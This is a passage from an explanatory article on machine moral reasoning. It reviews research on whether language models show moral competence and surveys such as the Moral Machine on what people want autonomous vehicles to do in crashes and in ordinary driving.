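Baum and colleagues say the robot's acts will be morally justified, assuming it learns good reasons, and the judge's feedback determines which reasons it learns. Dargasz would eventually like humans to be the judges, perhaps with help from ethicists, and worries about leaving the judging to public opinion.

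The robot does reason, in that it derives a duty from facts and rules when nobody wrote down a duty for that combination of facts. It can also gain new rules and change their order, which a fixed list can't do. But suppose a judge told the robot it should have left the drowning man alone because the package was late. If it could register lateness, it would add the rule, rank it above rescue and walk past the next person in the water. A child given the same instruction might well ask why a package matters more than a man's life. The robot's procedure has no step for asking this, so it is still a rule-follower, though a much better one than a car with a list of exceptions. To be more than that, it would need to be able to reject a correction because of the other reasons it had learned.

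## Do language models reason about morality?

If someone tells a chatbot that a robot should leave a man to drown because its package is late, the chatbot will normally object and explain that a life matters more than a delivery. The Saarbrücken robot can't do this. Chatbots run on large language models, neural networks that developers train first to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text and then to give answers that people approve of. Developers don't have to write moral rules for them one at a time. But the training text includes many explanations of why lives matter more than property, so a model could produce the right explanation either by weighing the reasons or by reproducing what people usually write.

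### Performance and competence

Many people prefer an AI's moral reasoning to other people's, and even to that of the Ethicist, the New York Times advice column. The philosopher Joshua May described these findings to UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, but he thinks researchers went too far when they credited the models with moral expertise. He co-wrote *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, February 2026) with Haas and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities.

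Haas and colleagues apply the distinction between moral performance and moral competence to language models. A model that advises a driver to wait behind a cyclist performs well, but it shows competence only if it gave that advice because of the danger to the cyclist. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) traces the distinction to the linguist Noam Chomsky, who separated a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language from their use of it on a particular occasion.

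Competence matters in practice because nobody can test every case in advance. A hospital that let a model allocate organs would want to know how it would treat patients unlike any in the tests, and Haas and colleagues think competence would be the best evidence of that.

The most basic obstacle to measuring moral competence is what *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) calls the facsimile problem: a model may imitate moral reasoning without having any stable commitments. Familiar dilemmas can't expose the imitation because the training text probably contains them, along with decades of commentary.

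Models are also brittle. Haas and colleagues cite a case in which models gave substantially different, and sometimes opposite, answers to identical questions when researchers asked for a short open-ended response instead of offering multiple choice. The format of a question doesn't affect what is right, so at least one of two opposite answers didn't come from the moral considerations alone.

Another obstacle is that moral considerations interact, which Haas and colleagues call moral multidimensionality. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but usually not if the lie protects a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. A tester also cannot use one list of irrelevant facts for every case. Rain, for example, doesn't affect whether a driver should return a borrowed book, but it affects how much room he should give a cyclist.

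The last obstacle is pluralism. Norms vary between cultures and areas of life, so a tester often has no single right answer to mark against. The same model can also argue from several incompatible moral viewpoints. If it defends utilitarianism in one conversation and Kantian ethics in the next, it may understand both theories, or it may lack a commitment to either. UAB Reporter notes that no clever test will solve this problem, and Haas and colleagues suggest that an international effort may have to develop separate tests for different cultures.

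For the other obstacles, they propose adversarial tests, designed to reveal imitation, and confirmatory tests, designed to find positive evidence that a model responds to the right considerations. An adversarial question should be new and invite a wrong answer that sounds right. Their example involves artificial insemination and a family in which a father becomes a half-brother. The case sounds like incest, a subject with plenty of text to imitate, but it need not involve sex between relatives. If a model condemned the arrangement as incest, that would suggest it was responding to the vocabulary.

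A confirmatory test varies the details of one scenario. In the cyclist case, a tester could replace a steady adult with a wobbling child, which should make the model more cautious, and then move the scene from Tuesday to Thursday, which should not affect its response. The tester would also repeat each version in different words and formats. May doesn't believe any current system has moral competence, though he thinks future ones might.

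### What the existing tests measured

Most published evaluations test something much simpler than moral reasoning. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to mid-2025 that tested the moral abilities of language models, and tallied what they measured.

| What the study did | Papers, out of 69 |
|---|---|
| Tested the model's verdicts | 68 |
| Compared its verdicts with reference answers | 52 |
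| Asked the model to justify its verdicts | 33 |
| Checked consistency across similar or repeated questions | 28 |
| Assessed the quality of the reasoning | 27 |
| Tested whether it could weigh the morally relevant features | 23 |
| Tested whether it knew when it needed more information | 3 |
| Checked whether its justifications actually grounded its verdicts | 0 |

The reference answers usually come from experts or paid members of the public, so a high score shows that a model can predict what those people think. Snoswell and colleagues object that reasonable people disagree about most hard moral questions, and that averaging their answers doesn't produce a truth to measure against. They would rather judge a model as we judge each other, by whether it avoids clearly unreasonable verdicts, gives adequate reasons, treats similar cases alike, and makes only understandable mistakes.

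Snoswell and colleagues' strongest criticism is that nearly all the tests use scenarios that have already been simplified. A tester who writes "Should Sam break his promise to help an injured stranger?" has already picked out the morally relevant details and omitted the rest. Snoswell and colleagues compare this to doing 99% of the work for the model and then grading it on the last 1%. Among the 69 papers they examined, they found one possible exception, and only five papers used anything besides text.

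### Ready-made and buried moral features

Moral sensitivity is the ability to pick out what matters from a mass of other facts. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) tested it directly in *Discerning What Matters*. They gave each respondent a story and asked for up to five morally relevant features, the weight of each, the reasons it mattered, a conclusion about what to do, and any further information that would help. The respondents included six language models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, Meta's Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek's V3.

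Their first experiment used twelve dilemmas from earlier papers. In one, where the moral issue is obvious, a technology reviewer called Emma receives a product she finds "subpar and potentially harmful to users" and must choose between criticising it publicly and keeping her relationship with the company.

Kilov and colleagues also recruited 22 members of the public to write answers, and picked the best human answer to each dilemma. Then 590 other people compared answers in pairs and chose the better one on each of the five tasks. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turned these choices into a score, β, for each respondent. The chance that judges prefer A's answer to B's is

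P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B))

The human answers score 0. A model that scores 0.33 would beat them about 58% of the time, and one that scores −0.35 would win about 41% of the time.

For the second experiment, Kilov and colleagues wrote twelve new stories without morally loaded language and mixed the morally relevant details with irrelevant ones. In one, Ethan volunteers for a cat rescue and visits a home to see whether it is suitable for a cat. The story includes the weather, a passing train and Ethan's height, along with the fact that the family's three children are thin, have holes in their clothes and try to hug him. Ethan reports that the home is unsuitable, and his boss tells him not to discuss what he saw with anyone else. The question is what he should do now. The word "neglect" never appears, so a reader has to notice unprompted that the children may need help.

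This time, the human respondents included professional moral philosophers and another 22 members of the public, and 586 people judged the answers. The table gives the scores that differed significantly from the public's. A dash means no significant difference.

| Model | Spotting features, ready-made | Spotting features, buried | Weighting features, ready-made | Weighting features, buried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
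| GPT-4o | +0.33 | – | +0.28 | – |
| o1 | +0.24 | – | +0.25 | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.17 | −0.14 | – | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +0.14 | −0.35 | +0.18 | −0.34 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | – | −0.21 | – | −0.17 |
| Llama 3.3 | – | – | – | – |

With the ready-made dilemmas, no model did significantly worse than people on any of the five tasks, and four did better at spotting features. With the buried ones, no model did better than people at spotting or weighting features, and three of the six were worse at spotting them. No model differed significantly from people in giving reasons or reaching a conclusion in the second experiment, and Gemini 1.5 Flash was better at identifying what further information was needed.

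The advantage over people therefore disappeared when the models had to find the moral issue themselves. But the human answers were not typical, because Kilov and colleagues chose them partly for identifying substantive moral features. They then compared these with each model's first answer. This can't explain the reversal by itself, since they did the same in both experiments. Still, each experiment had only twelve stories, and different people answered them in each, so some of the change may come from stronger human answers in the second.

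The judges' ratings are another reason for caution. They didn't rate the philosophers significantly above the public on any task. Perhaps moral philosophers are no better than other people at everyday dilemmas, or perhaps picking the best public answers removed the difference. Or perhaps the judges couldn't recognise better reasoning, in which case the models' scores would be weaker evidence that the models reason well.

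### Newer models and irrelevant detail

All six of those models are now old. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, tested eight newer ones, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20, and reached a more optimistic conclusion. They had a language model write 1,000 short moral stories and made noisy versions of each. Some versions included irrelevant details, and others came after an unrelated chat or a short, unrelated narrative that was either emotional or neutral. The eight models listed the morally relevant features of both the clean and the noisy versions.

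To compare the lists, Kilov and colleagues used software that turns a piece of text into 4,096 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. If **u** and **v** are the number lists for two texts, their similarity is

cos θ = (**u** · **v**) / (|**u**| |**v**|)

which is 1 when the two point in exactly the same direction. They matched each feature with the closest one in the other list and averaged the scores. Lists for unrelated stories averaged 0.61, while the averages for clean and noisy versions of the same story ranged from 0.80, for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, to 0.86, for Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20. The noise often changed how many features a model listed, but the features themselves stayed much the same. A tiny older model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, scored close to the level for unrelated stories in several conditions, so the method can detect failure.

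Stability is necessary for moral sensitivity, but it isn't enough. Kilov and colleagues point out that a model that produced the same generic list for every story would look perfectly stable. The averages can also hide a serious omission. If nine out of ten features have matches at 0.89 and the tenth, say the neglected children, has nothing closer than 0.60, the average is still 0.86.

The stories were also easier than Ethan's in one respect. Kilov and colleagues selected them with a dictionary of morally charged words, favouring the stories that scored highest, whereas the earlier experiment had removed such words. A model could therefore have found the moral features by their vocabulary and ignored the noise because the noise lacked it. The 2026 study also had no human respondents, and it does not establish whether newer models would beat people on cases where the moral features are buried.

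*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), by Shaw and colleagues, tests whether irrelevant text changes models' moral judgments. It draws on situationism, the view in psychology that trivial features of a situation can sway what people do. The researchers placed mild, emotionally coloured anecdotes with no moral lesson alongside moral dilemmas. According to *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026), the anecdotes could shift the models' judgments by more than 30%, even when the dilemmas were fairly clear-cut.

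*Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports a similar effect in seven models. The researchers rewrote each situation so that the narrator expressed a positive or negative emotion unrelated to the act. Positive emotions made the models more likely to find the act acceptable, and negative ones made them less likely to. The added emotions reversed up to 20% of yes-or-no verdicts, though more capable models were less susceptible.

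The 2026 study by Kilov and colleagues used anecdotes from Shaw and colleagues' collection and found stability where Shaw and colleagues did not. But Kilov and colleagues asked only for a list of features, while Shaw and colleagues looked at judgments, and they tested different sets of models. Both results could even be true of a single model, which would list the same features before and after a sad anecdote but judge the act differently. That would count against the model's competence, because something besides the listed features would be determining its verdict.

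### Listing considerations and weighing them

Zhu and Lazar also defend the models using MoReBench, a test whose results had counted against them. *MoReBench* (Handoko, Siegel and Lee, 2026) presents the test as a measure of how models reason as well as what they conclude. Philosophers wrote a checklist of points that a good analysis of each dilemma should cover, and an automated judge scored the models' answers against it. Zhu and Lazar thought this was unfair because the philosophers had set out to list everything relevant and the models had not. So they gave the models the philosophers' task and had the same judge check how much of the philosophers' checklists the models' checklists covered.

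| Model | Score for a free-form answer (%) | Human checklist covered by the model's checklist (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9 | 89.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2 | 88.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5 | 86.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.4 | 81.2 |

In a further comparison of eleven models, Zhu and Lazar found that considerations listed only by the models outnumbered those listed only by the philosophers by 2.26 to 1. They also found that 44% of the human criteria broke MoReBench's rule that criteria should be general. Rewriting the criteria to comply raised the models' scores by an average of 18.4 points, so part of the models' apparent weakness came from the criteria.

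However, the table gives a reason to doubt that writing checklists measures moral reasoning. Llama 3.2 3B, which is small enough to run on a phone, covered nearly as much in its checklists as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its free-form answers were far worse. Zhu and Lazar infer that even small models know a lot about what matters morally, which is plausible. But a checklist rewards breadth, so a model can do well by listing whatever usually comes up in discussions of, say, pregnancy or whistleblowing. The larger models were much better at using such points to build an argument, which is closer to what "reasoning" normally means. Zhu and Lazar accept that checklists show knowledge and free-form answers show the ability to organise it.

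Lazar worked on both the sceptical experiments of 2025 and the two hopeful studies of 2026, so the hopeful studies don't come from independent groups. To his credit, he revised his view when he had new evidence. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* observes that researchers reach different conclusions partly because they define moral competence differently. Some now look for structure in a model's answers instead of comparing them with people's. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* proposes structural conditions that a competent agent must meet, and *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tests for transitivity. If a model puts honesty above loyalty and loyalty above obedience, it should also put honesty above obedience. A model could pass this test with a terrible ranking, but it is hard to say what a model's values are if its ranking is inconsistent.

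### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

A model can list the right considerations and argue well, yet have reached its verdict in some other way. Hooker and Kim's objection to reasons produced after the event applies especially to language models, because they are best at producing plausible text. The gap that Snoswell and colleagues found is therefore serious. Researchers asked for justifications in 33 of the 69 papers, but none of them investigated whether the justifications had anything to do with the verdicts. Snoswell and colleagues urge researchers to borrow from work on the faithfulness of "chain of thought", the intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. Steps are faithful if the answer depends on them.

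In the cyclist case, suppose a model writes "The rider is a wobbling child, so the car should wait." A tester could change the rider to a steady adult and keep everything else the same. If the model still advises waiting, the child's wobbling wasn't decisive, though it could have been one reason among several. The tester could also edit the model's intermediate steps before it answers, for instance by deleting the sentence about the child or replacing it with a claim that the rider is steady. If the verdict stays the same whatever the steps contain, the model isn't using them to reach it.

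The experiments with emotional wording suggest another way to check a model's explanations. When a narrator's bad mood changes the model's verdict, a truthful explanation would have to mention the mood. If the explanation mentions only the act and its consequences, as a sensible moral argument would, it omits a cause of the verdict.

People would often fail these checks too. They judge more harshly when they are irritable, and they justify their judgments with reasons they thought of afterwards. So an occasional mismatch wouldn't show that a model has no moral competence, unless we are willing to say the same of most adults. A fair test would give people and models the same altered cases and compare how often each makes mistakes.

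### Two readings of the evidence

On the hopeful reading, language models are sensitive to moral reasons, though imperfectly. This would explain why their lists of features remain stable despite so much noise, why they produce considerations that philosophers missed, and why emotional wording affects more capable models less.

The sceptical reading is that the models reproduce patterns in how people talk about morality. This explains why some models did worse without words like "harmful" to mark the moral issue, why a question's format or a narrator's mood can change a verdict, and why a very small model can write a checklist nearly as good as a large one's. This reading fits the older models better than the newer ones, but the newer ones were given an easier test.

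These readings predict different results in cases that combine unfamiliar situations with plain moral stakes. If a model responds to reasons, it should identify the hungry children in a story about cats, change its verdict when a relevant fact changes, and keep its verdict when only the wording changes. Editing the reasons in its chain of thought should also affect its answer. If it is reproducing patterns, its mistakes should depend on the vocabulary. It would judge the unusual insemination case wrong because it sounds like incest, or miss a danger described in neutral words that it would detect if the story used the word "danger". Researchers would have to run all these tests on the same model, because a model that passes one of them could still combine stable features with unstable verdicts.

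A model that passed all these tests would be hard to dismiss as an imitator, because its behaviour would depend on the morally relevant facts even in cases its training text didn't cover. This is most of what Haas and colleagues mean by competence. The model still might not satisfy Sparks, who wants a machine that can question the goals its makers trained into it, and it wouldn't satisfy Véliz, who thinks that only something with feelings can value anything.

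A language model might also fail to act on what it understood. Snoswell and colleagues think that models grasp moral concepts far better than they act on them, and Kilov and colleagues warn that their 2026 results are about analysing written cases and don't carry over to conduct. The difference is large for driving. A language model that explains why a car should wait behind a cyclist usually starts from a sentence that mentions the cyclist, whereas a car has to find the cyclist in its sensor data and then wait.

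## What do surveys show that people want an autonomous vehicle to do?

If engineers can't build a car that judges for itself what is right, they could ask people what it should do. Researchers have asked millions of people, but seldom about ordinary situations such as passing a cyclist. Most of their surveys describe a crash in which someone is certain to die and the car's software determines who.

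### The car people approve of and the car they would buy

In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) report six online surveys of a total of 1,928 US residents. They recruited respondents through Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people small sums for short tasks. *Science* published the paper in 2016.

The first survey asked 182 people about a car that had to kill either its one passenger or ten pedestrians. Most respondents (76%) said that killing the passenger was the more moral choice. They also rated how such cars ought to work on a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise deaths), and the median answer was 85. Only 67% expected manufacturers to program cars that way.

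The second survey (451 people) varied the number of pedestrians from 1 to 100. When the car could save only one pedestrian, an average of 23% approved of killing the passenger, and approval rose with the number of pedestrians. So respondents wanted the passenger's death to save more than one life.

In the third survey (259 people), some respondents had to imagine being in the car with a family member. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) adapts one of these scenarios, in which 20 pedestrians appear in front of a car on a bridge. The car can hit them, or it can swerve through a barrier and drown everyone inside. Even with a relative on board, respondents rated sacrificing the passengers as more moral than not. But when they rated their likelihood of buying each kind of car, on a scale up to 100, the median was 19 for the car that minimised deaths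 and 50 for the car that protected its passengers.

The fourth survey (267 people) found the same gap by another method. Respondents divided 100 points among several algorithms. An algorithm that would kill the car's passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but only 33 for use in a car the respondent would buy.

Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma. People seem to agree that everyone would be better off if all cars minimised deaths, but each buyer has an incentive to choose a car that protects its own passengers. Governments often solve such problems by law, for instance by requiring parents to vaccinate children before they start school. But in the fifth survey (376 people), average support for legally enforcing these sacrifices was below the midpoint in every scenario, though it was higher for software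 than for human drivers. In the sixth (393 people), the median likelihood of buying an autonomous car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it.

Bonnefon and colleagues conclude that a law meant to save lives could cause more deaths than it prevents, because it could delay the switch to safer cars. Suppose that in a hypothetical country, human drivers kill 40,000 people a year and driverless cars would prevent 90% of those deaths. A one-year delay would then lead to 36,000 more deaths. If the law saved an extra 100 lives a year in unavoidable crashes, it would take 360 years to make up for that delay.

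But the argument works only if people buy what they say they would buy. These respondents earned 25 cents each for answering questions about a car that was not for sale, and Bonnefon and colleagues warn that the gap may not last. Robotaxis also change the decision, because passengers choose a ride and a price rather than a car to own, and may never wonder whom the car would sacrifice.

Answers can also depend on whose point of view people take. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* found that participants who took the pedestrian's point of view were the most willing to sacrifice the passenger, and those who took the passenger's were the least. Everyone became more willing as the number of pedestrians rose, but those who took the passenger's point of view remained somewhat reluctant.

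Zackova and Romportl (2018), in *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption*, found no clear effect of this kind. They asked some Czech respondents to imagine sitting in a car about to hit someone who had fallen in the road, and asked others to vote on a rule for such cars. The pedestrian would have died in 73.3% of the first group's answers and 79.7% of the second's. With 363 answers in all, that difference could easily be due to chance. Both groups roughly agreed with the Americans, since only about a quarter of respondents would kill the passenger to save one pedestrian.

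### Thirteen crashes at a time

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan also planned the much larger Moral Machine, which went online in June 2016. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analyse about 40 million decisions by more than two million people in 233 countries and territories.

Each screen shows two pictures of a driverless car whose brakes have failed. The car stays on course in one picture and swerves in the other, and a different group of one to five characters dies in each. In one example, staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, while swerving kills the car's passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. The user answers the question "What should the self-driving car do?" by clicking on one of the two pictures. The user cannot answer that both outcomes are equally bad or that the car should toss a coin.

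A session has 13 of these dilemmas, one of them completely random. The other 12 include two on each of six contrasts:

- humans or pets
- more characters or fewer
- the young or the elderly
- people of higher or lower social status
- the fit or the less fit
- women or men

In each of the 12 dilemmas, the software randomises three other factors: which group dies if the car stays on course, whether one group is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. This produces about 26 million possible dilemmas, so a user is very unlikely to see the same one twice.

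Randomising everything lets the researchers separate the factors. If the children in the pictures always crossed legally and the elderly always jaywalked, nobody could tell whether users were sparing youth or obedience. For each factor, Awad and colleagues calculated an average marginal component effect, which for age is

effect = P(spared, if young) − P(spared, if elderly)

averaged over all the combinations of the other factors. The result was 0.49. The car always spares one group and kills the other, so a difference of 0.49 means that users spared the young group about 75% of the time and the elderly group about 25%. The invented figures below show how an average like this could arise if legality were the only other factor.

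| Age dilemma | Young spared | Elderly spared | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the young are crossing legally | 88% | 12% | 0.76 |
| Only the elderly are crossing legally | 61% | 39% | 0.22 |
| Average of the two | 74.5% | 25.5% | 0.49 |

The average depends on the mix of dilemmas as well as on what people think. If the second kind were three times as common as the first, the same views would produce an effect of about 0.36. The average also hides disagreement. An effect of 0.49 could mean that everyone leans towards sparing the young, or that three users in four always spare them and the fourth always spares the elderly. The measure is still convenient, and researchers now use it to compare language models with people, as in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026).

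Users most strongly preferred sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the elderly. Their next strongest preferences were for sparing pedestrians who cross legally and people of higher social status, followed by sparing the fit and women. Their weakest preferences were for sparing pedestrians over passengers and for staying on course, and Awad and colleagues think these two are probably too weak to matter much for policy.

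Among individual characters, users spared babies, little girls, little boys and pregnant women the most. A lone girl's probability of being spared was 0.15 higher than a lone adult's. This gap is much smaller than the one between young and elderly groups, so much of the age effect may come from users sacrificing the elderly rather than sparing children in particular.

### Three clusters of countries and one self-selected sample

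Awad and colleagues also grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by similarity. They gave each country nine scores, one for each factor, and used software that repeatedly joins the most similar countries or groups of countries. This produced three large clusters.

| Cluster | Examples | How its preferences differ |
|---|---|---|
| Western | North America and much of Europe | Stronger than the Southern cluster on sparing humans over pets |
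| Eastern | Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia | Weaker on sparing the young and people of higher status |
| Southern | Latin America, France and some territories with French influence | Stronger on sparing the young, people of higher status, women and the fit, and much weaker on humans over pets |

These are differences of degree. People in the Eastern cluster still preferred to save the young over the old, but less strongly than people in the other two clusters. Preferences for pedestrians over passengers and for people who obey the law were about equally strong in all three clusters.

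Some national differences are what one might expect. Users in richer countries with stronger legal institutions were harder on jaywalkers, and users in countries with more economic inequality gave more weight to social status. Awad and colleagues take such correlations as a sign that the data are reliable. The correlations make it unlikely that people were clicking at random, but they don't show that the users were typical of their countries.

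The users selected themselves by visiting the website. Awad and colleagues think these users probably resemble the "Internet-connected, tech-savvy" people who will adopt driverless cars early, and they say policymakers shouldn't treat the results as the final word. Having forty million answers makes chance error small (the age effect has a standard error of 0.0008), but it doesn't correct any bias from who chose to answer.

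Awad and colleagues divided the 492,921 users who filled in a survey about themselves by age, education, gender, income, politics and religion, and no division reversed any of the nine preferences. Men and women, for example, both spared women more often, though the preference was stronger among women. Adjusting the sample to match a country's population would therefore probably change the size of the effects but not their direction, unless people who visit such websites differ from the rest of the population in some other way that affects their preferences.

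### What happens when people can choose equal treatment

Bigman and Gray (2020) argue in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that the Moral Machine found preferences for unequal treatment because participants could not ask for equal treatment. They tested this on 2,352 people in Britain and the United States. One randomly chosen group had to say, for instance, whether cars should kill men to save women or kill women to save men. The other group could also choose to treat the lives of men and women equally.

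When people had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7% saved the women, but when they could choose to treat both equally, 97.9% did so. People were assigned to the two groups at random, so most of those who saved the women when forced to choose would presumably have preferred equal treatment. About 80% also chose to treat children and elderly people equally. Equal treatment was the most popular answer to every question except the one about saving more people or fewer.

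Bigman and Gray worried that people might like the third option only because it didn't mention killing. In a second study of 843 Americans, they reworded it to say that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still wanted the car to ignore gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%). But 53.1% wanted the car to spare people who obeyed the law over people who broke it. In a third study, 993 Americans chose between two cars to allow on the road. One considered only features of the situation, such as the number of people, and the other also considered age, gender and status. Most (89.9%) chose the first car.

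They also ask what would have happened if the Moral Machine had made users choose between black and white pedestrians. The totals might have revealed racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wanted racist cars. So a forced choice can bring out a tendency that people would reject as a policy, though not every forced choice necessarily does. Someone might also think that age shouldn't normally count but still use it to break a tie.

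Awad and colleagues replied in the same issue of *Nature* that Moral Machine users could have ignored age by basing their choices on the other factors, and that if millions had done so, the age effect would have disappeared. They also objected that the wording of Bigman and Gray's third option was too pleasant. "Treat the lives of children and elderly people equally" describes the same policy as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately, but few people would want to choose the second wording. When Bigman and Gray reworded the option in their second study, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

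Their best evidence came from a previously unpublished part of the Moral Machine. After 13 dilemmas, users could open a page with nine sliders, one for each factor, and set how much each should count. Putting the age slider in the middle meant valuing young and old equally. The sliders of 585,531 users still showed strong preferences for humans, more lives, the young and pedestrians who cross legally. The most common position was the middle for gender, fitness, staying on course and pedestrians over passengers. The two methods gave clearly different results only for social status, where users had spared people of higher status in the dilemmas but set the slider to equality.

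Users could ask for equality by setting a slider to the middle, but each slider started at an estimate based on the user's own earlier choices, and people tend to stay near the number they are shown. More than 99% of users moved at least one slider, but fewer than 200,000 moved the least-adjusted one. To check whether the starting positions had affected the results, Awad and colleagues looked only at users who had moved the relevant slider, and found the same pattern. Even these users might have stayed near the starting estimate, for example by moving the age slider from a strong preference to a mild one without going all the way to the middle.

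The two teams agree more than their exchange suggests. Neither found that people explicitly want cars to favour the rich, the fit or women. They still disagree about age, which matters because Germany's official guidelines forbid cars to distinguish between people by age. A fair test would ask the same people both kinds of question and mention death equally plainly in every option.

### Asking the same question a week later

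A survey can measure real preferences only if people would give roughly the same answers on another day. The Moral Machine can't show whether they would, because almost nobody saw the same dilemma twice.

For *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people about six well-known dilemmas in which someone could sacrifice one person to save five, then asked them again six to eight days later. They changed the characters' names to make the dilemmas harder to recognise. Respondents answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it". They gave a different rating the second time in 49% of cases, and in 14% they moved from one side of the scale to the other. The rate of these reversals ranged from 8% for the easiest dilemma to 20% for the least stable.

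*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) reports a similar figure. Across its studies, people changed their answers to controversial scenarios about 10–18% of the time on average, and more often when they found the decision difficult or took longer to make it. Neither paper used the Moral Machine's questions, but people are probably not much more consistent about driverless cars.

Instability on this scale would do less harm to an average than one might think. Suppose everyone has a settled view but gives the opposite answer by mistake with probability *e*. Two answers will differ if exactly one is a mistake, so a reversal rate of 14% means that

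2*e*(1 − *e*) = 0.14

which gives *e* ≈ 0.076. Mistakes multiply a measured effect by 1 − 2*e*, or about 0.85, so a true age effect of 0.58 would appear as 0.49. The survey would underestimate the preference but get its direction right. One person's answer to one hard dilemma would be much weaker evidence of what that person thinks.

The calculation assumes that people have settled views, which their answers sometimes fail to reflect. Some people may have no view about the hardest cases and make one up when asked, which would also explain why difficult decisions change most. Averaging their answers would then give a precise number, but not an estimate of any view they held.

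### From clicking to steering

People might also choose differently when driving than when answering a survey. In *How does the method change what we measure?*, Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues (2019) presented the same kind of dilemma in several ways. Participants approached two obstacles, each a person or an animal, and chose which to spare. Some used an ordinary screen and had unlimited time to choose, while others wore a virtual reality headset and had about four seconds. Everyone saw some dilemmas as realistic road scenes and others as text.

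The 85 participants in this first study made similar choices under all these conditions. Across this study and a second one with 93 participants, people spared children in about 90% of cases, the elderly in about 10%, and women or girls in about 60%. The one notable difference between words and pictures was that participants in the second study valued the elderly more in the realistic scenes. This may be because the label "elderly" makes people think only about age, or because the animated pensioners didn't look very old.

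Severe time pressure had a bigger effect. With only 1.2 to 1.6 seconds to react, participants in the second study favoured the young less. They may have had no time to weigh the victims' ages, misidentified people, or pressed the wrong button. This is a reason not to copy what drivers do in emergencies, since engineers have months to think about a car's rules.

Other virtual driving experiments support the preference for saving more lives. Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017), in *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, found that people generally steered to spare the most characters and that other variables had limited influence. Results from virtual versions of the older runaway trolley dilemma have been less consistent. According to *Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19 for the study of moral judgment*, some experiments matched written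 surveys, while in others people were more willing to sacrifice one person to save several than they were in the surveys.

Sütfeld and colleagues conclude that virtual reality and text measure much the same thing. That seems right for these dilemmas, although their participants were mostly students and knew that nobody would really die. The experiments show that it makes little difference whether people click or steer. But they can't settle the dispute with Bigman and Gray, because the virtual drivers had to hit one of the two obstacles, so a driver who valued everyone equally had no way of showing it.

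The Moral Machine's forced choice also excludes braking, which most drivers would do first, because the car's brakes have failed. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* describes a survey in which people preferred the car to stay in its lane and make an emergency stop by default, whether or not this led to the best result.

### Judging ordinary driving

Far fewer studies ask about situations that drivers actually face. *Morality on the road* starts with a parent who is ten minutes late for school when the traffic light turns yellow, a situation in which the parent can stop and nobody has to die.

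*Goodness behind a wheel*, by Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026), uses this scene and others like it. In each story, the driver is a good or a bad person, obeys or breaks a traffic rule, and has a minor collision or none. The good parent is caring and the bad one is abusive. Participants rated how morally acceptable the driver's conduct was, from 1 to 10, so they could approve or disapprove of any combination.

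The first study divided 457 professional ethicists into a group that read the stories and a group that watched them as animated videos. The second showed videos to 146 students in a room with a 360-degree screen. The table shows how much each feature raised the average rating.

| Change in the story | Ethicists, text | Ethicists, video | Students, 360-degree video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good driver instead of bad | +1.06 | +3.72 | +3.27 |
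| Obeys the rule instead of breaking it | −1.37 | +1.66 | +0.88 |
| No collision instead of a collision | +1.97 | +0.13 (not significant) | +0.73 |

The driver's character mattered in every version, and most in the videos. The effects of the other two features depended on the format. Ethicists who read the stories rated drivers who broke the rule higher than those who obeyed it, while ethicists who watched the same stories rated them lower. Cecchini and colleagues have no compelling explanation for this. They suggest that readers may have seen the violations as trivial, but similar participants in *Morality on the road* had read the same stories and preferred drivers who obeyed the rules.

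The result for character also needs some caution. The videos opened with a parent abusing a child or a man being cruel to a stray dog, which would be hard to put aside when judging the person's driving at a junction. All the drivers were also human. Cecchini and colleagues suggest that people may see kindness or aggression in how a driverless car accelerates and gives way, but they didn't test this.

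Answers about ordinary scenes are therefore not necessarily more dependable than answers about crashes. The crash surveys produced similar results in text and in virtual reality, but answers to the more realistic questions changed with the format, perhaps because a story leaves more for the reader to fill in than a picture of three people in front of a car. The realistic questions are still useful because they show how people judge someone's driving, whereas the Moral Machine asked only who should die.

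### What survives a change of method

The table compares the main preferences about whom to save across four methods. A dash means that the studies described here give no result.

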